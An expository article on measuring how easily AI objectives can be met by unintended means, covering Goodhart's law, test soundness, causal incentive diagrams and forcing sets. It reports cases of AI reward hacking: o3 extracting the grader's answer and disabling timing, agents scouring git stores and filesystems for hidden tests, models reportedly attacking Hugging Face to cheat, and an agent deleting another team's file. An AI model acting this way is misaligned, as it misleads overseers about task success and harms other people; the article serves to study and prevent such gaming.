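# Measuring how easily an objective can be met by unintended means

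## Objectives, proxies and why a measure is wanted

An objective is the condition or score that someone gives an agent to achieve. The agent can be a person or a company, but most writing on the subject concerns AI systems that act in several steps, such as a program that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. The intended goal is what whoever set the objective wanted. Goals are often hard to write down or check, so people substitute something easier, called a proxy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some everyday proxies: user ratings in place of helpful conversation, benchmark scores in place of competence, and passing unit tests in place of working code.

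A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the correct one. A developer who wants a bug repaired can tell a coding agent to make all the tests pass. The repair is then the intended goal, and the passing tests are both the objective and a proxy for the repair. The agent may reach the objective by unintended means, which are means the objective's author would reject, such as deleting the test that fails. If the tests then pass but the bug remains, the result is a false pass, which meets the objective but not the intended goal. A false fail is the reverse, such as a sound repair that fails a badly written test. An agent can also reach the intended goal by means the author may well reject, such as copying a working repair from somewhere it was not supposed to look.

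A plan is a complete course of action, such as opening a file, changing a line, running the tests and stopping. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. One policy can produce many plans, because language models usually choose their output partly at random. An agent given the same bug twice may repair it the first time and delete the test the second, so an accurate description of its behaviour is a set of plans with a probability for each.

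Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, and training shifts the policy towards actions that receive higher numbers. For coding agents, the reward function and the objective are often the same. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training environments built from real software repositories, where the agent is rewarded for solving a task if the test suite passes.

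### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The best-known version, repeated in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The pressure is optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly someone selects plans for a high score on the proxy.

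*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more exact. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G(s), defined for every state s of a system, but who can act only on a metric M(s). The regulator sets a threshold c and accepts every state in which M(s) ≥ c. An instruction to make all tests pass has this form, with M as the share of tests that pass and c equal to 1. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between G and M, which can happen through four mechanisms.

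- Regressional: where the proxy is the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone, to take the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), will end up with people who are taller than they are good.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Instruments for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a reading up there goes with more damage than the same scale would suggest lower down.
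- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the metric and adds nothing to what the pupils have learned.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, causes the collapse. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to collect it.

The regressional mechanism requires no cleverness, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the extremes. For tasks given to AI agents, the adversarial mechanism is more pressing, since an agent with access to files and commands can act on the metric itself. This concern is fairly new in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models optimised against a learned score, left out the adversarial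 mechanism because its models were too weak to manipulate the score. It also warned that its results might break down once models were strong enough to do so, as they now are.

### Two documented cases

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. In one standard research task, the agent has to descend several levels and find a character called the Oracle, which earlier methods often failed to do. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent using a reward distilled from a language model's judgments of progress in the game, and it was recorded as succeeding 40% of the time. They then looked at the recordings. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating it causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen changes its appearance at every step, and often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle.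 The check for success tested only whether the Oracle's image was next to the agent, so it recorded a win.

The second case comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier AI models. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, compared the kernel's output with it, and timed the run. o3 wrote a "kernel" that traced back through the running program to find the scoring code's correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation the timing relied on, so that its solution appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

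The NetHack agent had no knowledge of what its designers wanted, but o3 could recognize that at least one of its exploits went against the user's intention. When METR asked it after that exploit whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

### Why "it can be gamed" is too weak a verdict

A reviewer who looked at either task beforehand could have correctly written "this objective can be gamed". But that is true of nearly every objective, so the verdict doesn't help anyone choose between a careful specification and a careless one. Dharna and colleagues recommend distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments, and report that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute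 (AISI), every model attempted to cheat some of the time.

The verdict can also stay the same when an objective becomes harder to game. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a weekend at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, when one model's score on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%. The agent had found the reference solutions in the version history that came with each task. The team closed that route, reviewed more samples, and found further exploits. The objective was therefore still gameable after the repair, although the easiest exploit was gone.

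Gui also tested models in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it. The attempts escalated from searching the repository's history, to searching the raw store in which the version-control program git keeps its data, to sweeping the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. They were concentrated on the hardest problems. All of them failed, which again would be left out of an answer that said only that agents will try to game the environment.

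A designer needs to know how easily the agent can game the objective, how often it will, and how much harm that will do. Ease depends on the agent as much as on the wording. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a block-stacking task in which the reward was for the height of a red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it on a blue one. That was easy to find. The yellow mold was much harder to find, and earlier algorithms in the same environment had missed it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification where a poorer one would stay close to the intended solution. A specification that held up against last year's agent may therefore fail with this year's, even if its text is unchanged.

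Frequency varies just as much. o3 exploited its objective in 0.7% of runs on one of METR's task collections and in every run of one task from another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which the rates of different models on a single set of scenarios ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

Some exploits are merely odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbots' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned these creatures, and the mentions became more frequent, eventually appearing in conversations where nobody had selected that personality. Other exploits do damage. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a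 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Rogero notes that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

For some tasks, it seems enough to know whether a loophole exists. If a single exploit would be ruinous and the agent is good enough to find any exploit that exists, then a loophole is reason not to deploy, whatever its probability. AISI mentions cyber operations and military decision-making as areas where unintended actions may do that much harm. But this covers few of the decisions designers face, because they rarely choose between an objective with loopholes and one without. More often they have two flawed test suites, or one flawed test suite and the option of a weaker agent or a slower human check, and to choose among those they need to know how easily each can be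 exploited.

### A running example

A small example with invented numbers is enough to try out the measures. A developer wants a bug fixed and tells a coding agent to make all tests pass. The agent will follow one of five plans.

| Plan | Probability before selection | Do all tests pass? | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 0.04 | Yes | Intended |
| Edit the tests | 0.01 | Yes | Unintended |
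| Hard-code the expected outputs | 0.03 | Yes | Unintended |
| Partial fix | 0.30 | No | – |
| No useful change | 0.62 | No | – |

An agent can edit the tests until the faulty code passes. It can also leave the tests alone and hard-code the outputs, which means writing code that returns exactly the values the tests check for without doing the calculation. Rogero reports that current agents do both.

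The probabilities make up the reference distribution, which describes the agent's plans before any selection for the objective. They are the frequencies the developer would see over a great many attempts, counting failures as well as successes. Selection begins when the developer discards failed attempts or trains the agent on successful ones.

Someone deciding whether to put this agent to work would want answers to the following questions, in roughly this order. The first has to be answered before the others because the other measures can't be calculated until the author has decided which routes to reject.

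1. Which ways of meeting the objective would its author reject?
2. Can the agent meet the objective at all without them, or does every successful plan include at least one action from some particular set (a forcing set)?
3. If the agent reports success, how probable is it that it used unintended means?
4. Would a different proxy for the same goal be safer, in the sense that fewer changes of policy, or none, would raise the proxy while lowering what the author cares about?
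5. How hard can the developer select for a high proxy score before the real results start to get worse?
6. How much would the specification have to rule out before only intended ways of meeting it were left?
7. Once the agent is running, in what fraction of runs does it use unintended means?

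## Deciding what counts as an unintended means

A plan uses unintended means if it meets the objective but includes a step that the objective's author would object to. It is usually easy to check whether a plan meets the objective, because the tests either pass or fail, but deciding whether the author would object to a step takes judgment, and careful people can disagree about it.

### Sound and complete tests

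The simplest starting point is to consider only the agent's results, not how it got them. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, formalizes false passes and false fails using two sets. Ŝ is the set of outputs that pass the test, and S* is the set of outputs that meet the goal. A false pass is an output in Ŝ but not in S*, and a false fail is an output in S* but not in Ŝ. A test is sound if Ŝ ⊆ S*, which rules out false passes, and complete if S* ⊆ Ŝ, which rules out false fails.

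Suppose an agent has to write a program that computes some function, and the test checks the program on a few of the possible inputs. Every correct program passes, so the test is complete. But a program that looks up the tested answers and returns a wrong default elsewhere also passes, so the test is not sound. Writing such a program is the hard-coding plan from the running example. Most unit tests have this weakness.

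Passing a sound test proves that the goal is met. Passing a test that is only complete doesn't prove this, though it may be good evidence if false passes are rare. But if no permitted attempt can pass a complete test within a given amount of work, then none can meet the goal within that amount of work either.

Most tests are neither sound nor complete, and for these Sunehag derives a simple identity:

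P(pass the test) − P(meet the goal) = P(false pass) − P(false fail)

The probability of passing is the probability of both passing and meeting the goal, plus the probability of a false pass. The probability of meeting the goal is that same joint probability plus the probability of a false fail. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared term, so the difference equals the probability of a false pass minus that of a false fail. The table applies this identity to four imaginary test suites, each with 100 attempted repairs.

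| Case | Pass and good | False pass | False fail | Fail and bad | Test success | Goal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 40% |

In the first three cases the pass rate equals the rate of good repairs, yet suite A has no errors and suite C misclassifies every repair. Suite D has a gap of ten points but half as many errors as suite B. Comparing the two success rates therefore shows a developer only the difference between two error rates. Measuring each error rate requires inspecting individual repairs, including some that failed the tests.

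Errors of this kind can distort comparisons between agents. τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's policies. The AI company Anthropic measured scores of 70.1% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 and 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark's airline tasks. After Anthropic corrected several faults in the tasks and their grading, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%. Some of the corrections changed the tasks themselves, so the rise can't be attributed entirely to false fails. Still, the faults had obscured a difference of about ten points between the models.

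An unsound test is most dangerous when a false pass takes little work. Sunehag compares the least work needed to pass the test with the least work needed to pass it and also meet the goal. If the first amount is smaller, every pass obtained with the least work fails the goal, and the difference is the extra work needed to meet it. For example, hard-coding three expected values may take a minute when the repair would take an afternoon. A developer can often estimate both amounts before any agent runs.

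### Bad results and bad routes

Sunehag's sets contain outputs, so a working repair counts as a success however the agent produced it. The person who sets the objective may also care about the method. Either the result or the method can be wrong while the other is acceptable, as these ways of making all the tests pass show.

| | The bug is gone | The bug remains (false pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Author accepts the route | Proper fix | Honest attempt that misses an untested case |
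| Author rejects the route | Working repair copied from a forbidden place | Hard-coded outputs |

A count of false passes includes the honest mistake but misses the copied repair, while a count of unintended means does the reverse. Either count can be the right one, but a developer who confuses them will fix the wrong problem. Better tests would catch the honest mistake, but only a check on the agent's steps would catch the copying. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists checks that look only at the final state among the causes of cheating by agents, because they leave the intermediate steps unconstrained.

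Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how much such checks miss. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. GPT-5, acting as judge, then read the company's policy, the reference information for the task and the whole transcript. It checked, among other things, whether the agent had obeyed the policy and had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes contained a violation, and Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes". Disqualifying them reduced the share of tasks that a model completed on all four attempts from between 18% and 58% to between 2% and 24%.

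These figures are high partly because the criteria are broad. An agent fails for misdescribing a rule to a customer as well as for skipping an authorisation step, and many of the violations may be mistakes that did nothing to help the agent succeed. The transcripts GPT-5 judged also included its own. The study is good evidence that checking outcomes misses a great deal, but it does not show how often the agents took shortcuts.

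### When a mismatch is a defect

An objective almost always differs from the goal, but the difference can be harmless. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write G_H(π) for the value of a policy π by the human standard and G_S(π) for its value by the specified one. If G_S(π) = a·G_H(π) + b, where a is positive and both constants are the same for every policy, the two values can differ for every policy but still rank all policies identically, so optimising either one selects the same policies. For example, a test suite that awards ten points per correct answer instead of one differs in this way and does not need repair.

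Let Π be the set of available policies and Π_H the acceptable ones among them. The mismatch makes the objective defective if some policy in Π has the highest score G_S but lies outside Π_H. In the running example, each plan corresponds to a policy that always follows it. Three plans reach the top score because all tests pass under each, but two of them are unacceptable. If the developer makes the test files read-only, the plan of editing them is no longer in Π. Hard-coding is still available, so the defect remains, but it is smaller even though the wording of the objective hasn't changed.

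Sienicki and Sienicki call this a possible defect, because a tie-break or a permission may still keep the agent from choosing the bad policy. They also point out that a trained agent need not maximise the score it was trained on. If it settles for the second-best score, it may choose an unacceptable policy even when every top-scoring policy is fine. A reviewer should therefore look at the policies the agent is likely to reach as well as the top-scoring ones.

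### Causal influence diagrams

Some unacceptable routes can be found on paper, before the agent runs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can affect and how that bears on its score. To draw and use one:

1. Draw a node for the agent's decision, a node for the utility (the quantity the agent is to maximise), and a node for every other variable that matters, including chance events.
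2. Draw an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows may not form a loop, and none may leave the utility node.
3. For each variable X, look for a directed path that starts at the decision, passes through X and ends at the utility.

If there is no such path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, meaning no reason to influence X as a way to raise its utility. Formally, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has the incentive if this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy. Without a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so replacing X's value makes no difference.

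Everitt and colleagues prove a weaker converse: if the path exists, at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the diagram produces the incentive. The incentive may still be absent in a particular case, so a path is a reason to investigate further.

One example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's later opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system cannot change those, so it has no control incentive on them. It can have one on the later opinions, because they lie on a path from its decision to its utility. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system may do better by showing posts that stir strong emotions. The designers can remove this path by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions.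 This works only if the model estimates what the original user would have clicked, without absorbing the effect of earlier posts.

A diagram of the bug repair has two paths from the agent's edits to the passing tests, one through the program and one through the test files. The theorem treats both alike, so the developer still has to decide which is objectionable. The diagram also doesn't separate the proper fix from the hard-coded outputs, because both change the program. It becomes more useful if the developer splits the program's behaviour into two variables, its answers on tested inputs and its answers on all other inputs. Only the tested answers lie on a path to the utility, so the objective gives the agent no reason to get the untested answers right.

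Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also calls the analysis descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph. Having to know the relationships in advance is a serious limitation for agents with wide access to a computer. When o3 traced back through the running program to find the correct answer, it used a connection that few people would have thought to include in a diagram.

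### Taking a variable out of the agent's reasons

Sometimes the designer knows which variable the agent should leave alone but cannot say what value it should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a person's political beliefs are. They propose training the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variable. In practice, the designer calculates the reward as if that variable had the value it would have taken under some default action.

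The demonstration uses a simple simulated environment where an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so to earn the 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The agent can thus respond to the delicate variable without having a reason to change it.

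The developer in the running example can do much the same by treating the test files as delicate and always running the original copy of the tests, so that the agent gains nothing by editing them. Hard-coding the outputs still passes the tests, because it changes the program rather than the test files.

Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried their method on a simulated recommender system in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only where the delicate variable is stable, meaning that undirected behaviour is unlikely to damage it, and Farquhar et al. regard proving stability as an open problem. The designer also needs a correct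 causal graph. For effects more than one step ahead, the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions as well, because experiments alone cannot isolate the effect along chosen paths in the graph.

Whether side effects should count depends on what the author objects to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes them in its definition of an incentive to influence people, because successful optimisation changes people whether or not the agent aims to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention more narrowly, by the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. If the worry is that users' opinions will change at all, the broader definition is the one to use.

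*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path criterion to the training of language models. In its experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that those tests graded. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, so it earned high reward even though its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The paper's method optimises each step only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of the step's usefulness, so no path runs from writing the tests to the later reward for passing them. The resulting model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. It still had an incentive to mislead the overseer to win approval, and the method does not address exploits that take a single step.

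### Can anyone list the unintended means in advance?

The main objection to this is that a task's designer cannot know every unintended means beforehand. Nobody designing the NetHack task would have written "do not eat the yellow mold". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly point out that the usual practice of patching a reward after something goes wrong works only if the overseer can detect the bad behaviour.

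The objection is right about lists, but the measures only need a rule that someone can apply to a plan after seeing it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues offer a usable one when they define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". The condition "if they understood" matters because a judge who rules too soon can reject a good plan. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant.

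One approach is to list the accepted means and reject everything else. This suits narrow tasks where an unknown route could be disastrous. *MONA* takes a related approach. It aims to confine agents to plans that their overseers understand, and acknowledges that such agents will also fail to learn excellent strategies that overseers can't understand. Short lists also mark valid work as failed in ordinary tasks. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of doing the job.

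Another approach is to let the agent produce plans, preferably somewhere it can do no damage, and judge a sample of them. The author then has to consider only what the agent actually does. However, a sample can easily miss rare exploits. If an agent uses a trick in one run out of a thousand, a sample of a hundred runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Judges can also overlook exploits in the plans they review, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that advanced agents may hide misaligned intentions in very long chains of reasoning.

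A third approach is to ask several judges and publish their disagreements. In τ²-bench, for example, an airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expected agents to refuse such requests. Claude Opus 4.5 instead cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the passenger to a cabin class that allowed changes and then changed the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure. In the model's system card, Anthropic described a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions, but also credited the model with being helpful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented the behaviour as creative problem solving, but added that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other settings. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered the behaviour aligned, while the AI models he consulted disagreed with one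 another.

The disagreement is partly about whose view counts. Under the definition used here, whoever wrote the objective decides, in this case the airline, so a passenger's gratitude does not make the route intended. But this airline is fictional, so nobody could ask what it wanted, and each commentator assumed something different. With a real objective, the author should be named and should say, before any judging, whether a rule is meant to stop a particular method or an outcome. Making this clear also affected the model's behavior, as Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification.

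Where judges still differ, reporting a range is more honest than reporting an average. If all three judges reject the same 10 of 100 successful plans, and a total of 16 plans are rejected by at least one judge, the report should give 10% to 16%. The range shows how much the result depends on what each judge counts as unintended. It does not correct for judges' plain mistakes, which requires a separate estimate of how often they err.

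### Unintended is not the same as harmful

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an unexpected strategy may satisfy both the formal criterion and the intended requirements. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised observers, but it served the intended goal of winning at Go. An author who rejects every strategy that looks strange will discard some of a capable agent's best work.

Whether a plan uses unintended means is a separate question from how much harm it does. In one simulated conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 rebooked a grieving passenger, which went against the apparent purpose of the policy but would have cost a real airline little. An agent that carries out a harmful instruction exactly as its author wished, however, has used no unintended means. A reviewer can give each sampled plan two labels, one for whether the author accepts the means and one for how much harm the plan did and to whom.

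## Forcing sets: when every way to meet the objective uses certain actions

Once the author has decided which actions to reject, a reviewer can check whether the agent can meet the objective without them. Sometimes it can't. For example, if a test expects the wrong answer, no correct program will pass it, so an agent told to make all the tests pass must either cheat or fail.

A set of actions is a forcing set for an objective if every plan that meets the objective includes at least one action from the set. An objective forces unintended means if the unintended actions form a forcing set. AI safety has no established definition of the term, and this one draws on two older fields. The idea of a set that every successful plan must draw from comes from AI planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal. The name is from combinatorics, the mathematics of finite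 arrangements, where it means a partial description that fits only one complete arrangement. That sense helps in working out which requirements to add to an objective.

The closest published idea about AI agents comes from Mannucci and Sambin (2026), in *Positive Topology and Feasible Refinement*, a survey in mathematical logic with an appendix on AI engineering. It starts from a collection of runs and a list of properties that a run can have, such as "all tests pass" or "the agent edited a test". A set of properties *U* covers a property *a* if every run with *a* also has at least one property from *U*. If the unintended actions cover "all tests pass", they form a forcing set. Mannucci and Sambin pair covering with a relation called positivity, which holds between *a* and a set *V* if at least one run has *a* and no properties outside *V*. If *a* is "all tests pass" and *V* contains every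 property except the unintended actions, positivity means that at least one run passed all tests without any unintended action, which is true exactly when the unintended actions are not a forcing set.

### Landmarks and the deletion test

Planning programs represent a situation as a set of facts. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and taking it makes some facts true and others false. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, call a fact a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. For example, if a truck has to deliver a parcel, "the parcel is in the truck" is a landmark.

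*Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2009) uses a more general notion, the disjunctive action landmark. This is another name for a forcing set, since every plan includes at least one action from the set. Planning programs use such sets to estimate how much work remains before the goal. *DALAI* (Büchner, Christen and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition planner that relies on landmarks without the techniques that usually accompany them.

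A set of actions is forcing if deleting it from the available actions leaves no way to meet the objective. *Minimal Landmarks for Optimal Delete-Free Planning* (Haslum, Slaney and Thiébaux, 2012) uses the same fact in reverse: if a collection of actions cannot reach the goal, all the actions outside it form a landmark.

In the running example, three actions can make all the tests pass: writing the proper fix, editing the tests and hard-coding the outputs. If the developer removes the last two, the proper fix still works, so the unintended actions are not a forcing set. All three actions together are a forcing set, but this is not a flaw in the objective, because the set includes the intended action.

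Any set that contains a forcing set is also forcing, so large forcing sets are not very informative. To find a small one, Haslum and colleagues start with a set of actions that cannot reach the goal and try adding the other actions one at a time, keeping each only if the goal stays out of reach. The actions left out at the end form a forcing set that would no longer be forcing if any action were removed.

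A reviewer should also check that at least one plan meets the objective. If none does, every set of actions is forcing, even the empty set, because there is no successful plan to be a counterexample. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise note that, under their definition, every fact is a landmark in a task that has no solution.

Watching the agent cannot replace the test. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of a road map on which a traveller can get from A to D either through E or by a longer route through B and C. Their program first proposes E as a landmark because the quickest route to D passes through it. It then checks whether D can be reached without any action that leads to E, and rejects E because it can. Similarly, a developer who sees an agent edit the tests in all of a hundred successful runs can't conclude that the edits were necessary, because the agent may be taking the shorter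 of two open routes.

A forced action is also the opposite of a side effect, at least as Krakovna (2018) uses the term in *AI Safety*. She describes a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. A robot carrying boxes causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase it could easily have gone around. But if the vase blocks the only doorway and the robot can't move it safely, breaking it is forced. A penalty for disruption can lead the robot to go around the vase in the first case, but in the second the robot must either break the vase and incur the penalty or abandon the objective.

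### An exact answer is expensive, but a partial one is cheap

The deletion test is easy to run by hand on five plans, but in general it is very hard. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, and Helmert and Domshlak note that deciding this for a set of actions is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The test is hard because a plan could pass through so many situations. Forty facts, each true or false, allow more than a trillion combinations.

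Planners therefore use a simplified version of the task, the delete relaxation, in which no action ever makes a fact false. Once something becomes true, it stays true. The deletion test then works like this:

1. Remove the suspected forcing set from the list of actions.
2. Start with the facts that hold at the beginning.
3. Find every remaining action whose preconditions are among the facts collected so far, and add the facts it makes true.
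4. Repeat until nothing new appears.
5. If the objective is not among the collected facts, the suspected set is forcing.

Haslum and colleagues describe a way to do this in time proportional to the size of the task. The conclusion in the last step is valid as long as preconditions only require facts to be true. Every plan that works in the real task then also works in the simplified one, so an objective that can't be reached in the simplified task can't be reached in the real one either.

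If the simplified task is still solvable after the deletion, the set may or may not be forcing, because the relaxation can allow sequences of actions that are impossible in the original problem (*Relevance Score*, 2024).

This weakness matters for software because tests can conflict with each other. Suppose that for the same input one test requires the program to return 5 and another requires 6. Changing the program to pass either test breaks the other. In the relaxation, a test that has passed once counts as passed forever, so the agent can meet the objective by making the program return 5 and then 6, and the quick test wrongly indicates that an honest route exists.

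A stronger version of the check tracks pairs of facts. It would find that the two tests can't both pass, because neither change makes one pass while leaving the other passing. Helmert and Domshlak mention such checks as a possible basis for finding more landmarks. The computation remains manageable for pairs but grows exponentially with the size of the groups tracked.

### Environments that force unintended means

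Suppose one test in the running example contradicts the written specification. For instance, the specification requires prices to be rounded down, but the test passes only if the price is rounded up. The instruction is still to make all the tests pass.

| Plan | All tests agree with the specification | One test contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | Passes | Fails |
| Edit the tests | Passes | Passes |
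| Hard-code the expected outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Partial fix | Fails | Fails |
| No useful change | Fails | Fails |
| Are the two unintended actions a forcing set? | No | Yes |

After the developer deletes the two unintended actions, no action left on the list makes all the tests pass. The contradictory test has made gaming the only way for the agent to meet the objective, rather than just one way. Someone has to correct the test, because a more capable agent, a better-behaved agent or a stricter instruction would not help.

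Forcing means that success requires certain actions, but the agent can still stop and report the contradiction, which is what most developers would want. *The Troy Moment* (2026) examines that choice by giving agents an impossible task and varying what they know about their peers' behaviour, possible punishment and claimed authority.

Developers usually train and test coding agents on hundreds or thousands of repositories, some of which will contain faulty tests. The forced share of environments is the fraction in which the unintended actions form a forcing set. If 10% of the repositories contain a test that contradicts the specification in this way, the forced share is 0.10. Environments where no plan meets the objective, even by cheating, belong in a separate count. They satisfy the definition only because there are no successful plans to check.

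The forced share limits how often an agent can pass without using unintended means. With a share of 0.10, the limit is 90% of environments. If an agent passes in 95%, at least five percentage points of that must come from forced environments, where passing requires unintended means. In general, if an agent passes in a fraction s of environments and the forced share is φ, it succeeded by unintended means in at least a fraction s − (1 − φ) of all environments. When s is below 1 − φ, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The agent may also have cheated in environments where it didn't have to, so the true figure can be much higher than the bound, and estimating it requires the unintended share.

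Forced environments also distort both evaluation and training. An agent that declines to cheat can score up to ten points below one that cheats whenever passing requires it, although most developers would prefer the agent that declines. If the developer trains the agent on these environments and rewards only passing runs, every run rewarded in them will have used unintended means.

### Measuring the forced share

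It is much easier to show that an environment is not forced than to show that it is, because one clean success is enough. A developer can take a repair that a competent person has checked, run it against the tests and see whether they all pass. The agent must have been able to produce the repair within its time limit and with its permissions, so a fix that depends on downloading a library does not count if the agent has no network access.

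If the checked repair fails, the environment may be at fault, but the repair itself may be wrong or another repair might pass. To confirm that the environment is at fault, the developer has to find the failing test and show that no acceptable program could satisfy it, either with the relaxed deletion test or by comparing the test with the specification.

Some cases will remain undecided. Suppose a developer draws 300 repositories at random. A clean repair passes in 255 of them, a contradiction with the specification proves that 30 are forced, and 15 are unclear. The forced share of the sample is then between 0.10 (30/300) and 0.15 (45/300), and sampling error adds three or four percentage points on either side. Counting the unclear cases as unforced would give a single figure, but it would assume that every reference repair that failed was wrong.

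### Forcing in combinatorics

In the other sense of the term, a forcing set is a collection of clues that fits only one solution, such as the clues in a proper Sudoku puzzle.

Mathematicians have studied forcing sets mostly for perfect matchings. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some joined by edges, and a perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. *Graphs with large maximum forcing number* (Liu, Diwan and Zhang, 2025) defines a forcing set of a perfect matching as a subset of its edges that no other perfect matching contains. The matching's forcing number is the size of its smallest forcing set. The idea came from chemistry, where a perfect matching represents a way of placing double bonds in a molecule. Klein and Randić called the number the innate degree of freedom, and *Graphical properties of polyhexes* (Harary, Klein and Živkovič, 1991) introduced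 the forcing terminology. A benzene ring has six carbon atoms and two ways of placing its three double bonds. Fixing one double bond determines the other two, so each placement has a forcing number of 1.

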